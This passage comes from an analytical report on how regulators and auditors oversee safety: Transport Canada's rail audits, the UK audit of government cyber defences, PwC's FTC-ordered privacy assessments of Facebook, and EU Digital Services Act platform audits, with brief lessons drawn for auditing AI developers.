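Transport Canada, which oversaw 75 railways, said it had audited every one in operation at least once between April 2016 and March 2020. Its annual number of system audits had risen from about 4 to an average of 25, according to Transport Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety Oversight* (2021), a briefing note for the minister. In 2019–20 it chose 72% of its inspections on the basis of risk, up from 40% three years earlier.

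Follow-up, the main weakness at MMA, had also improved. The auditors sampled 66 inspections that required a railway to act, and the department had confirmed the corrections in 61 of them. The other five concerned minor matters such as trimming shrubs near crossings. The auditors also sampled 24 system audits. Railways had corrected every problem in 10 of these, and in the other 14 the department was still assessing the railway's plan or confirming that the railway had carried it out. The department had set no standard for how long this should take.

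Transport Canada's audits still determined whether a safety management system complied with the regulations, not whether it made the railway safer. The department also could not show that its inspections and audits had improved safety, or even how much they had improved compliance. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* rated progress satisfactory in four areas and unsatisfactory in two, one of which was the assessment of effectiveness.

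The department also did not take audit findings into account when it planned inspections. For example, one system audit had found that a company could not show that it gave employees the skills and qualifications their jobs required, and inspectors could have used this finding to decide where to look. The department did not store audit findings in its database, and its auditors had used the standard checklist in only 6 of the 24 audits sampled.

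Transport Canada had received all of this advice before. In 2007 a panel reviewing the Railway Safety Act found that the department seemed to treat a railway as compliant if it could show that the required processes existed. Parliamentary committees, the Safety Board, the department's internal auditors and a second review of the Act all raised the subject again between 2008 and 2018, and Transport Canada agreed more than once to do better. Over those 14 years it greatly increased the number of its audits but did not change what they tested.

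### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

This is partly because the question is hard to answer. Disasters are rare, so even ten years without one would be weak evidence that audits worked. Suppose that without audits Canada would have an accident like Lac-Mégantic once every 20 years on average, and that good audits would halve that rate. If such accidents occur independently, the chance of ten years without one is about 61% without the audits and 78% with them.

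Ordinary accidents are common enough to count, but they have many causes. Canada had 1,245 rail accidents in 2019, 17% above the average for the previous ten years. Traffic had also grown, so the risk per train may have fallen. Transport Canada reported in a briefing note that accidents fell by 12% over five years. The two figures could both be true because they use different baselines, but neither isolates the effect of oversight. Of the 72 people who died in 2019, 66 were trespassers or were killed at crossings, where much depends on drivers, pedestrians and the local authorities that maintain the roads. Canada also has too few comparable railways for the kind of statistical comparison that researchers make between firms with and without certified safety systems.

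The alternative is to use leading indicators, measures that should worsen before accidents happen. The department had some, including five-year trends in compliance with key rules, but did not track them consistently. They are also easy to misread, because inspectors will find more violations as they concentrate on the riskiest sites, even if railways are behaving no worse. The department's random inspections avoided this bias but made up only 15% of all inspections. Figures that railways report about themselves can also understate problems. The Safety Board found that MMA had failed to report 22 incidents over seven years.

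Karen Hogan, Auditor General by the time of the second audit, suggested that the department learn from other regulators. *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (Hogan, 2021), her opening statement to the transport committee, cited the Canada Energy Regulator, which had indicators for components of effectiveness. Britain's rail regulator had tools for assessing how well each company could manage health and safety risks, and compared the results from year to year. A US transit safety office had committed to monitoring the effectiveness of state safety agencies.

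The British approach seems the most useful for rare disasters because it does not require waiting for one to happen. An auditor can test whether a company finds its own hazards, assesses major changes before making them, and fixes faults so that they do not recur. MMA would have failed all three tests before July 2013. Passing them would be much better evidence of safety than a complete manual, though it would not prove that a railway was safe.

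### The department's reply

Transport Canada accepted all six of the 2021 recommendations. It promised to develop tools by November 2021 for measuring the effectiveness of each process in a railway's safety management system, with baselines and targets, and to begin effectiveness audits by December. Starting in April 2022, it would consult on changing the regulations. By December 2022, it would evaluate whether its oversight had improved railways' compliance, and it would use the results to plan its work from June 2023.

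Michael Keenan, by then the department's most senior official, told MPs that "many players" and "many factors" influenced safety, and that his staff were trying to isolate what each part of the system contributed. He also said, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *PACP Committee Report*, that auditors already held railways to stricter standards than before 2015. The committee asked the department for a series of progress reports, the last of which was to give the results of the evaluation in February 2023.

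*TSB Recommendation R14-05* (2025) shows that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada still had its 2014 recommendation open in March 2025. The Board rated Transport Canada's latest response "Satisfactory Intent", which is short of the "Fully Satisfactory" it gives when it closes a recommendation. The Safety Mag's *Transportation Safety Board flags 78 outstanding recommendations* reported that the Board's 2025–26 review of other responses found no progress in rail. The open recommendation means that Transport Canada had yet to satisfy the Board that its audits were deep and frequent enough to confirm that railways' safety systems worked, not that it had abandoned the effectiveness audits it had promised for 2021.

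## The UK audit of government cyber defences

Computer attackers study a target's defences and change their methods to get round them, so defences that were adequate one year may fail the next. The auditors of Canada's reactor and railways hardly faced this difficulty. In January 2025 the UK's public auditor, the National Audit Office, published *Government cyber resilience*, which examines whether central government's efforts to improve its computer defences were keeping pace with the threat. The National Audit Office concluded that progress was slow, that departments were less well protected than the government had estimated, and that the government would miss its main target for 2025.

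### How the auditors judged a changing threat

In 2022 the government set a target for its critical functions to be "significantly hardened" to attack by 2025, and another for the whole public sector to withstand known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. The 2030 target excludes unknown methods, so the government could meet it and still suffer a serious attack.

The auditors used their own criteria. They considered whether the centre of government had set departments clear goals based on risk and given them the right support and incentives, and whether departments had given cyber security enough priority and built the capability they needed. These criteria concern how the government manages the risk, so an auditor can apply them without predicting how the next attack will work.

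Between May and October 2024 the auditors held 42 interviews, including with officials from the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre (the government's technical authority), five other departments and the British Library. They also read briefings to ministers, threat assessments, progress reports and data from GovAssure, a new scheme for checking departments' defences. They listed no tests of their own on departments' systems.

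The auditors chose most of their interviewees in discussion with the Government Security Group, the Cabinet Office team whose work they were examining. This could have biased the evidence in the group's favour. But the auditors compared the group's account with those of departments, and still found that the group had no adequate way to measure whether its work was effective.

The threat was also hard to measure, because no public data showed how many attacks central government suffered or how severe they were. The auditors used partial indicators instead. Cyber incidents that central government reported to the data protection regulator rose from 65 to as many as 114 in a year, while attacks of all kinds reported to the National Cyber Security Centre fell slightly, from 2,005 to 1,957. Either number could change because victims became better or worse at noticing attacks. The National Audit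 Office's guide for audit committees, *Cyber security and resilience* (October 2025), noted that the Centre had still not published a unified statistical analysis of threats to the public sector. The finding that the government had fallen behind was therefore a judgement, based partly on warnings from government specialists.

### The value-for-money conclusion

The National Audit Office carried out a value-for-money audit and gave its conclusion in three paragraphs of ordinary prose. It credited the government with schemes that should improve its defences, but warned that serious incidents were likely to happen regularly and that the government "must catch up with the acute cyber threat it faces". It related this to value for money by arguing that attacks undermine government spending on the services they disrupt.

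An auditor giving reasonable assurance on controls would have tested them and stated, for example, that departments' network monitoring had worked as designed throughout the year. The National Audit Office made no such statement and gave no level of assurance, so a minister could not tell from its conclusion whether any particular department's controls had worked.

The auditors explained why defences were weak, which a standard audit opinion does not have to do. One in three cyber security jobs in central government was vacant or held by a temporary worker. Some departments had cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities.

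The auditors also asked whether the government was keeping pace with attackers, which an opinion confined to operating effectiveness would not have covered. They could therefore report that the government was falling short even though its defences were improving.

### GovAssure

Most of the evidence about departments' defences came from GovAssure. From 2018 the Government Security Group had set minimum security standards, and departments had reported each year, without independent checks, on how well they met them. The group estimated from these reports that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022.

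GovAssure replaced this system in April 2023. A department first describes its essential services and the threats it faces. It then identifies the critical computer systems behind those services, chooses which ones to assess, and agrees with the Security Group whether each must meet a baseline or an enhanced set of outcomes. The department assesses each chosen system and gathers evidence. An independent assessor reviews this work and recommends improvements, and the department and the Security Group agree on an improvement plan.

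The outcomes come from a framework written by the National Cyber Security Centre. It describes what a department's defences should achieve, whereas the old standards prescribed particular controls, so it leaves more room to change the controls as attacks change. Bella Powell, the Cabinet Office's cyber director, told MPs that the aim was to have several layers of defence (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). If an attacker gets past one layer by a new method, the department may still detect the intrusion or recover from it. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, added that the standards would rise with the threat. Raising them is sensible, but it will make results from different years harder to compare.

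In the first year, to July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of those systems. The National Audit Office reported that several fundamental controls had low levels of maturity across departments. These included asset management (knowing what equipment, software and data the organisation has), protective monitoring (watching for signs of attack) and response planning. In April 2024 the Security Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high.

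The 58 systems were not a random sample, so their results cannot be used to estimate a percentage for the whole of government. The Security Group had never tried to count the government's critical systems and thought the 72 were a small proportion of them. Powell said that her team had worked with departments to choose representative systems, and that some controls, such as asset management, give a good indication of how a whole organisation operates. The poor result is also more convincing than a good one would have been, because departments helped to choose the systems and supplied the evidence, and could have used both to look better than they were.

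Powell said GovAssure demanded so much evidence that officials had to balance it against work such as installing security updates, and that they did not intend to assess every system. By March 2025, departments had submitted about 100 assessments in the scheme's second year. Little described GovAssure as the second of three lines of defence, between a department's own daily checks and external auditors such as the National Audit Office.

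The Security Group had agreed improvement plans with departments by August 2024, but by November it had not asked for progress reports. Powell explained that departments would need at least six to twelve months to make real changes, and that much depended on their funding. The delay was reasonable so early in the scheme, but Transport Canada's oversight of MMA broke down at the same stage, between accepting a railway's plan and checking that the railway had carried it out.

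### Self-assessment compared with independent assessment

The results were much worse than the government had expected. Powell told the Public Accounts Committee that the share of organisations achieving the required level under GovAssure was substantially lower than the earlier 25%. But GovAssure introduced independent assessors and a more demanding standard at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some departments may have assessed themselves accurately against the old standard and failed the new one.

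GovAssure provides a fairer test because departments and independent assessors judged the same systems against the same outcomes. The National Audit Office found that departments had largely overestimated their resilience, and that those with the weakest defences overestimated it most. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told MPs that he had not expected the gap to be so large, but neither he nor the auditors said how large it was.

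A department that doesn't know what equipment it owns will not know what it has failed to protect, so the same weakness lowers its security and inflates the score it gives itself. If this is also true of AI developers, those with the poorest safety management will describe it most favourably, and a reader who compares companies' own reports could rank them in the wrong order.

### Legacy systems

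The Security Group excluded "legacy" systems from GovAssure. These are ageing systems still in use, often without updates from their makers, and many of the scheme's recommended controls would not apply to them. The National Audit Office thought they were probably less resilient than the systems GovAssure covered.

Departments had reported at least 228 legacy systems by March 2024. The government's central digital office gave 63 of them a red rating, meaning that operational and security problems were likely and potentially damaging. Departments had fully funded plans for dealing with 49 of the red-rated systems, but only 59 of the other 165.

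These ratings relied on departments' own assessments, which lacked detail and also covered matters other than cyber security. The government therefore did not know how exposed each system was to attack, or how well departments had contained the danger, for example by isolating an old system from the rest of the network.

In October 2023 criminals broke into the British Library's network, stole data and encrypted or destroyed many of its systems. The library concluded that its old network design had given the attackers wider access than a modern one would have, and that its old systems had slowed recovery. It was still rebuilding in January 2025. Powell put the cost at between £6 million and £7 million, more than 40% of the library's financial reserves.

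By January 2025 the government had assessed 319 legacy systems and given almost a quarter a red rating. The total had risen from 228 while officials were extending their search, so the increase does not mean that departments' technology had aged that quickly. When an MP asked how many systems remained, Joanna Davinson, the interim chief digital officer, said "we do not know". About 15% of the organisations her colleagues had consulted for a review of digital government could not say what legacy technology they had.

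### What Parliament could learn from aggregated findings

The auditors studied only systems that handle information classified as "official", not those classified as secret or above. They saw more than they published, including the data behind the GovAssure results. They did not publish any department's results or say how many systems had met their required outcomes. They did not say which details, if any, they had withheld for security reasons.

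The government shares the results of simulated attacks on departments even less widely. A Cabinet Office team carries out these attacks, which can show better than a document review whether defences withstand a determined opponent. According to Powell's evidence to the Public Accounts Committee, the results usually stay with the department because they contain sensitive details about its systems. Her team shares only anonymised findings about weaknesses common to several departments.

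MPs still learned from the published findings that the government would miss its 2025 target, which kinds of control were weak, and that shortages of staff and money were holding departments back. They knew enough to question officials closely, and Devine conceded that the government had probably recognised the risk more slowly than it should have.

But MPs could not see which departments were weakest, so they could not hold the people in charge of them to account. Combined results may not show whether defences are improving, because departments assess different systems each year and the average could rise just because they chose stronger ones. Combining results also protects 35 organisations much better than it would a handful of AI developers, whose identities readers could often guess.

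The committee's chair asked whether the UK could follow Australia, which regularly publishes the levels of resilience it finds across government organisations. Powell said that Australian officials had found that this helped to hold organisations to account, but that the UK also had to avoid giving attackers useful information. Little said the decision was for the government.

### The committee's conclusions and the government's response

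The Public Accounts Committee published its *24th Report* (2025) on 9 May. According to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*, the MPs found a "significant gap" between the size of the threat and the government's response. They thought departments could not respond and recover well enough even when they detected an attack. Computer Weekly's *Government will miss cyber resiliency targets, MPs warn* (2025) reported that the committee wanted a fundamentally different approach. The committee thought the Cabinet Office had to find a better balance between supporting departments, holding them to account and doing more of the work itself.

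Officials had accepted one of the auditors' main recommendations at the hearing in March, four months before the government formally replied in HM Treasury's *Government response to the Committee of Public Accounts Session 2024-25* (2025). They promised a plan setting out what each part of government had to do to meet the 2030 target, along with a stronger system for measuring progress. Powell expected to publish the plan in summer 2025.

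The government has since produced a cyber action plan. In later evidence published by UK Parliament, the deputy government chief information security officer described the risk as "critically high" and resilience across the public sector as extremely low. The official was citing reports from 2025, so the evidence does not show whether defences had improved since then.

Progress on legacy systems has been slower than promised. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a letter of May 2026 from the head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which took over the central digital office in 2024. He told the committee that five of its recommendations would take longer than planned, citing a shortage of resources and a reorganisation. The summary attributes the recommendations to a report on the use of AI in government, although the letter's title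 refers to cyber resilience. One delayed task was measuring legacy technology, which the department now expected to finish in autumn 2026, about two and a half years after the count of 228.

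## The privacy assessments of Facebook ordered by the US regulator

In April 2017 the accounting firm PwC, using criteria written by Facebook's managers, reported that the company's privacy controls had given reasonable assurance of protecting users' information over the two years to February. During that time Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users. PwC agreed with Facebook that its controls worked, whereas the UK's assessors found that government departments overestimated their own defences.

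### The 2012 order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, accused Facebook in 2012 of breaking its privacy promises, for example by letting app developers see information that users had chosen to share only with a limited audience. Facebook settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) set the company's obligations for the next twenty years. Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected users' information, and it needed their express consent before sharing the information much more widely than their privacy settings allowed.

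The order also required Facebook to run a written privacy programme. Facebook had to put named staff in charge, identify foreseeable risks, design and test controls against them, and adjust the programme when its circumstances changed. It also had to choose service providers that could protect the data they handled on its behalf. Developers of independent apps were not service providers under the order's definitions, and were not mentioned in its list of what the programme must contain.

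An outside professional had to assess the programme after the first 180 days and then every two years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. Each assessor had to list the controls, explain how they suited Facebook's business and met the order's requirements, and certify that the controls had operated throughout the period "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting privacy. Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, and later ones only on request.

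The FTC described these assessments to the public in stronger terms than the order used. In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC (2012) called the assessments "privacy audits" and said the auditor would certify that the controls "have adequately protected" users' information. That sounds like a statement that the information was in fact protected, whereas the order required only that the controls provide reasonable assurance.

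### What PwC examined

Facebook hired PwC for each of the first four assessments. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that 13 assessors spent 15 weeks on site for the first one and held more than 65 meetings. PwC's *Independent Assessor's Report on Facebook's Privacy Program* (2013) gave a clean opinion after PwC examined a sample of the evidence.

PwC's third report under that title (2017) covers 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017. It includes Facebook's own websites and apps and excludes companies that Facebook owned but ran independently.

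Facebook's managers wrote claims, called assertions, about the privacy programme and listed the controls that supported each one. The previous assessment had nine assertions and 61 controls, according to a letter to the FTC from Facebook (2015). The controls included background checks and training for new staff, a yearly assessment of privacy risks, and a "privacy summit" at which key staff reviewed the programme. In 2015 Facebook added a control on the risks of buying other companies.

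The assertions also served as the audit's criteria, which PwC (2017) called "Company-specific criteria". PwC tested the controls by questioning staff, observing procedures and inspecting documents, under the American accounting profession's attestation standards. It did not examine whether Facebook complied with the law. It concluded that the controls had worked effectively enough throughout the two years, "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". Its opinion therefore covered the programme as Facebook had described it.

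The FTC released the report with heavy redactions, because Facebook and PwC regarded much of it as trade secrets or confidential business information. One of Facebook's letters about the report sets out the new control on acquisitions, numbered H-6, but the FTC blacked out the text. A reader can therefore learn that the control existed and that PwC tested it, but not what it required. PwC's contract with Facebook is not public either, as Megan Gray noted in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), a working paper from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society.

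The FTC's staff had the full reports and asked about their scope in June 2015 and June 2017. The questions quoted in the released letters all concern companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its replies to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded them to the FTC. In 2015 PwC also offered to speak to the FTC's staff directly.

### The Cambridge Analytica dates

Cambridge Analytica got the data through Aleksandr Kogan, whose app collected information about its users and their Facebook friends. The app collected the data in one assessment period, and Facebook discovered this in a later one.

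| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Kogan's app collects the data |
| 11 February 2015 | PwC's second assessment period ends, and the third begins the next day |
| Late 2015 | Facebook learns that Cambridge Analytica has obtained the data |
| 12 April 2017 | PwC gives its clean opinion on the third period |
| March 2018 | After the affair becomes a public scandal, the FTC announces that it has reopened its case against Facebook |
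| June 2019 | PwC submits a highly critical report on the fourth period |
| July 2019 | The FTC announces a new settlement |

Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) pointed out that Facebook had made its discovery during the period PwC was assessing. It is not publicly known whether Facebook told PwC. According to 9to5Mac, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, it was also unclear whether Facebook had to. The 2012 order did not specify what the company must disclose to its assessor. It required Facebook to keep for five years any document that called its compliance into question, and to show it to the FTC on request, but the FTC would have had to know what to ask for.

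If PwC knew about the transfer, it wrongly decided that the matter did not affect its opinion. If it did not know, either its questions were too narrow or Facebook failed to answer them fully. Rules for auditing AI developers could prevent this uncertainty by requiring developers to give their auditors a list of known incidents.

### Why the opinion was clean

The timing of these events explains little about the assessments' findings. Kogan's app collected the data before the period covered by the 2017 report but during the period covered by PwC's second report (2015), so an auditor could have examined the collection then. Facebook's response to the discovery fell within the period covered by the 2017 report.

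Scope is a slightly better explanation. The data had already left Facebook's systems when Kogan passed it on, and the order told Facebook to look for risks of its own unauthorised collection, use or disclosure of information. On a narrow reading, that did not cover an app developer's misuse of data. But the order also required a programme designed to protect the confidentiality of users' information, and required Facebook to adjust it after any event that might affect how well it worked. It is hard to see how the loss of data on millions of people would not be such an event.

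PwC's next report, which covers the two years to February 2019 under the same order, also weakens this explanation. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC found that Facebook did not properly authorise app developers and had no adequate process for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by third parties. PwC said it could not complete the work, but that if it had, it would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough to give reasonable assurance. By then, PwC evidently considered developers and incidents part of the programme. The report shows that the 2012 order allowed an assessor to reach an unfavourable conclusion, though it does not prove that the controls were equally poor before 2017.

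Many critics blamed PwC's reliance on management's statements. Gray argued that such an assessment can be circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on that basis. She was right about the benchmark, which came from Facebook. But PwC also gathered evidence of its own by observing procedures and inspecting documents.

These methods can still miss a great deal. Gray cited a security expert's example of a company with a rule requiring strong passwords. One reviewer confirms that the rule exists, while another tests whether the system accepts a weak password. At Facebook, the second approach might have meant building a test app and seeing how much data it could collect about people who had never used it.

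Gray also thought that an audit based on management's assertions would rarely uncover problems that management had overlooked. But Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica by late 2015. An auditor could have asked for the most serious incidents of the past two years and followed each one from discovery to repair. A random sample would have been much less reliable. If Facebook had recorded 1,000 incidents and PwC had checked 59 of them at random, PwC would have had about a 6% chance of including this one.

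The most convincing explanation is that the criteria were narrow. PwC could confirm that Facebook assessed its risks every year without deciding whether it had assessed them well. But the order also required the assessor to explain why the controls suited a company of Facebook's size and activities, so PwC could have challenged them. Gray found that PwC mostly repeated the order's wording and said that management had considered these factors when developing the criteria. She also criticised assessments of this kind for failing to trace where consumers' information went, to identify the company's privacy promises, or to look for violations of the order.

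The FTC's later allegations also suggest what the criteria left out. In announcing the 2019 settlement, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had taken inadequate steps against apps it knew were breaking its rules. Suppose Facebook's control was to ask the developers of those apps to delete the data and confirm that they had done so. If staff followed that procedure every time, the control would be operating effectively, but it would be poorly designed because staff wouldn't have to check whether the data had been deleted.

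### The defence of the assessors

An opinion that a programme gives reasonable assurance does not rule out breaches. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2013), a separate report on one of Facebook's advertising products, included the usual warning about the inherent limits of controls. A company with more than a billion users will have breaches even if it runs a good programme, and an auditor who treated each one as proof of failure could never give a clean opinion.

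This defence depends on Cambridge Analytica having been an isolated lapse that a sound programme then dealt with, and the FTC later alleged that the programme itself was inadequate. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations of the 2012 order: misrepresenting users' control over their privacy, misrepresenting what Facebook made available to third parties, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The last allegation is close to the opposite of what PwC had certified. Facebook settled, so no court decided whether the FTC or PwC was right.

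The defence also leaves the public with less assurance than the FTC had led it to expect. If an assessor can properly give a clean opinion despite a leak of this size, which the company had known about for more than a year, users can infer very little from that opinion about the safety of their own data.

### How the 2019 order changed the assessments

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. The company still chose its assessor, but it now presented its candidate to an independent privacy committee of its board as well as to the government. The FTC could now remove an assessor as well as approve one. Facebook selected the consulting firm Protiviti, and the FTC's staff and the Department of Justice approved the choice. Facebook remained the client, which can give an assessor a reason to be lenient. After the first assessment, the others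 still came every two years, whereas the EU now requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

The new rules on evidence directly addressed the criticism of PwC. The FTC (2019) required the assessor to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. It also prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting facts to the assessor. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, so Facebook had not written the benchmark.

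The assessor now had to identify gaps and weaknesses in the programme. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, supervise outside apps more closely, and report to the FTC any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The FTC should therefore learn of another incident like Cambridge Analytica from the company, regardless of what the assessor finds.

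### Whether the changes worked

Protiviti's first assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021. In the accompanying letter, Facebook (2021) said the report ran to more than 230 pages and showed that the new order had been "a watershed moment". Facebook said it had rebuilt its privacy programme from scratch and that the board's privacy committee had met Protiviti four times in six months. It acknowledged that more work was necessary.

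The FTC drew a much harsher conclusion from the same report. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in May 2023, quotes Protiviti's finding that the "gaps and weaknesses" called for substantial additional work. The FTC's staff thought the number of deficiencies and the severity of the worst ones created substantial risks to the public. Some of the deficiencies were in the management of third parties, the area that had led to the 2019 case.

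Outsiders cannot easily tell which reading is fairer because the FTC blacked out most of the details, including how many weaknesses Protiviti had found. According to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*, Facebook said the FTC had decided what to redact, with advice from Facebook and Protiviti.

The new assessments seem to have informed the regulator better than the 2017 one did. Protiviti described specific weaknesses, and the FTC used them as grounds for action. The change in the rules may not be the only reason. The privacy programme was only six months old, so an assessor would have expected to find gaps. PwC had also reported serious weaknesses in 2019, under the old rules, after the scandal had shown where to look. A better test would be whether an assessor working under the new rules finds a serious problem before the press does.

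The FTC also accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of misleading users. It alleged that Facebook had promised to cut off apps' access to the data of people who had not used the apps for 90 days, but had kept sharing some of it until June 2020. It also alleged that, between 2018 and 2019, coding errors in a messaging app for children had let them talk to contacts their parents had not approved. These events ended before Protiviti's first assessment period began, so they are not evidence of how well it did its work.

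The FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps. This would make the assessor's findings much harder to ignore. But it would also let a firm hired by Meta hold up its products, which would increase the pressure on the firm to report favourably.

Meta called the action a "political stunt" and promised to fight it, according to JD Supra (2023). The commissioners had voted 3–0 for it, although Courthouse News reported that one, Alvaro Bedoya, had reservations. The FTC's findings were preliminary, and Meta had the right to respond. The FTC's case page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a November 2024 decision on whether the Commission had the power to modify the order. That was more than three years after Protiviti reported the weaknesses.

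## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The US regulator ordered Facebook's assessments in a settlement with that one company, whereas the European Union requires a yearly independent audit of every "very large" online platform and search engine, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This requirement is in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on how online services deal with illegal content and wider social harms. Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024 and the second round a year later. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these services, fined the social network X for breaching three obligations. All three had been within the scope of X's first audit, which gives readers a rare chance to compare an auditor's findings with a regulator's.

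### What the law requires

The company chooses and pays its auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the detailed rules and requires the company to check first that the auditor is independent and has the right expertise, including in algorithms. A firm that audits the company's accounts may do this audit too, but one that helped develop its compliance controls should not. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), the consulting firm FTI declared that its team had not worked on any X matter in the previous 12 months and that its fee did not depend on the result.

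The auditor has a right to access all the data it needs, as well as the company's staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. The company must not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. It must attach its contract with the auditor to the audit report, whereas PwC's contract with Facebook never became public.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", always with reasonable assurance. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

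A company that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, and must justify rejecting any of them. It has three months to publish the audit report, and may redact confidential information. The company's response to the auditor can be brief. For example, when X's second auditor commented on the company's arrangements for out-of-court disputes, X (2025) replied that the auditor had not recommended any measures.

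### The first two rounds

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that large accounting firms did most of the first-round audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X was the only one of the eight social media platforms to hire a firm outside the four largest accounting networks.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds.

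| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinions that were negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because a company that fails one obligation gets the same result as one that fails twenty. The conclusions on single obligations are more useful, and KPMG, which audits these platforms and so has an interest in the matter, saw a steady improvement in them. But the percentages leave out every obligation on which the auditor did not conclude. Some of the change may also come from the auditors. X replaced FTI, which had found many faults, with the accounting firm BDO, which found no breaches. Wikipedia went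 from the only service with no negative conclusions to the one with the highest share of them.

The auditors worked to different standards. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) follows ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard. FTI followed the standards of ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, and took reasonable assurance to mean a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved". The Commission defines it as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" and makes no exception for when that level would be costly to reach.

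Not all of them kept to the three conclusions, either. The report on YouTube published by Google (2024) has a category called "partial compliance (negative – except for)". A year later, the report on its app store, published by Google (2025), added another for partial failures that the company had remedied. The extra categories give useful detail but make companies harder to compare.

### Obligations under investigation

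In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The Commission was investigating both companies. EY said it could not form an opinion because the investigation might produce significant evidence against Facebook that EY did not have.

Holznagel found no legal basis for this. Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation, and the company can redact sensitive material from the published report. EY also confirmed that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors thus avoided the obligations most likely to have been breached.

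BDO gave a fuller defence for declining to conclude on ten of X's obligations in 2025. BDO said it did not know why the Commission had opened its investigations or what benchmarks the Commission was using, so it could not identify every risk or design suitable tests. This argument has some merit, because the Commission does keep its investigations secret. But an auditor's job is to judge the company's conduct against the law, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. In the first round, FTI had assessed X's risk management while the Commission was investigating the same subject.

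BDO then called its overall opinion "negative", although it said the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten omissions. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and issued no overall opinion. A reader who saw only the word "negative" would have assumed that BDO had found X in breach of something.

Besides the ten omissions, BDO examined only the design of X's arrangements for another 14 obligations, because X's managers stated that nothing had happened during the period to trigger them. That is plausible for some of the 14, such as the duty to respond to a crisis declared by the Commission, but surprising for others. For example, X must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and it is hard to believe that a network of its size had no such users in ten months. BDO's conclusions covered actual operation for 51 of the 75 obligations.

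### Auditing the assessment of risks

Articles 34 and 35 of the Act come closest to what an AI developer's safety framework is meant to do. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, fundamental rights and children. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce these risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

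Under the Commission's rules, the auditor checks whether the company "diligently identified, analysed, and assessed" the risks. This includes examining how the company judged their probability and severity, which scientific evidence it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor also checks whether the company's risk-reduction measures together deal with all the risks, and compares how the company handled each risk before and after introducing the measures.

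The auditor must test the internal controls that the company uses to monitor its risk assessment and mitigation measures. For the assessment and measures themselves, the auditor must at least analyze the available information. The auditor is required to run tests, including tests of algorithms, only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks the tests are necessary.

EY's audit of YouTube consisted mostly of reviewing documents. EY "inspected the scoring criteria, thresholds, and rationale" YouTube had used to rate the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned those criteria or judged the risks itself. An auditor working this way can establish that a company scored its risks consistently, but not that it scored them correctly or listed all of them.

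FTI was more critical of X. It accepted X's general assessment process as compliant, apart from a missed deadline, but thought it was not rigorous enough. It wanted full assessments of each recommender system (the software that chooses which posts a user sees) and of X's policy of making some posts less visible instead of removing them. X had not kept the supporting documents for its assessments for the required three years. FTI found X's measures to reduce risk ineffective, partly because X did not measure whether its controls worked and had not applied any controls to its algorithms.

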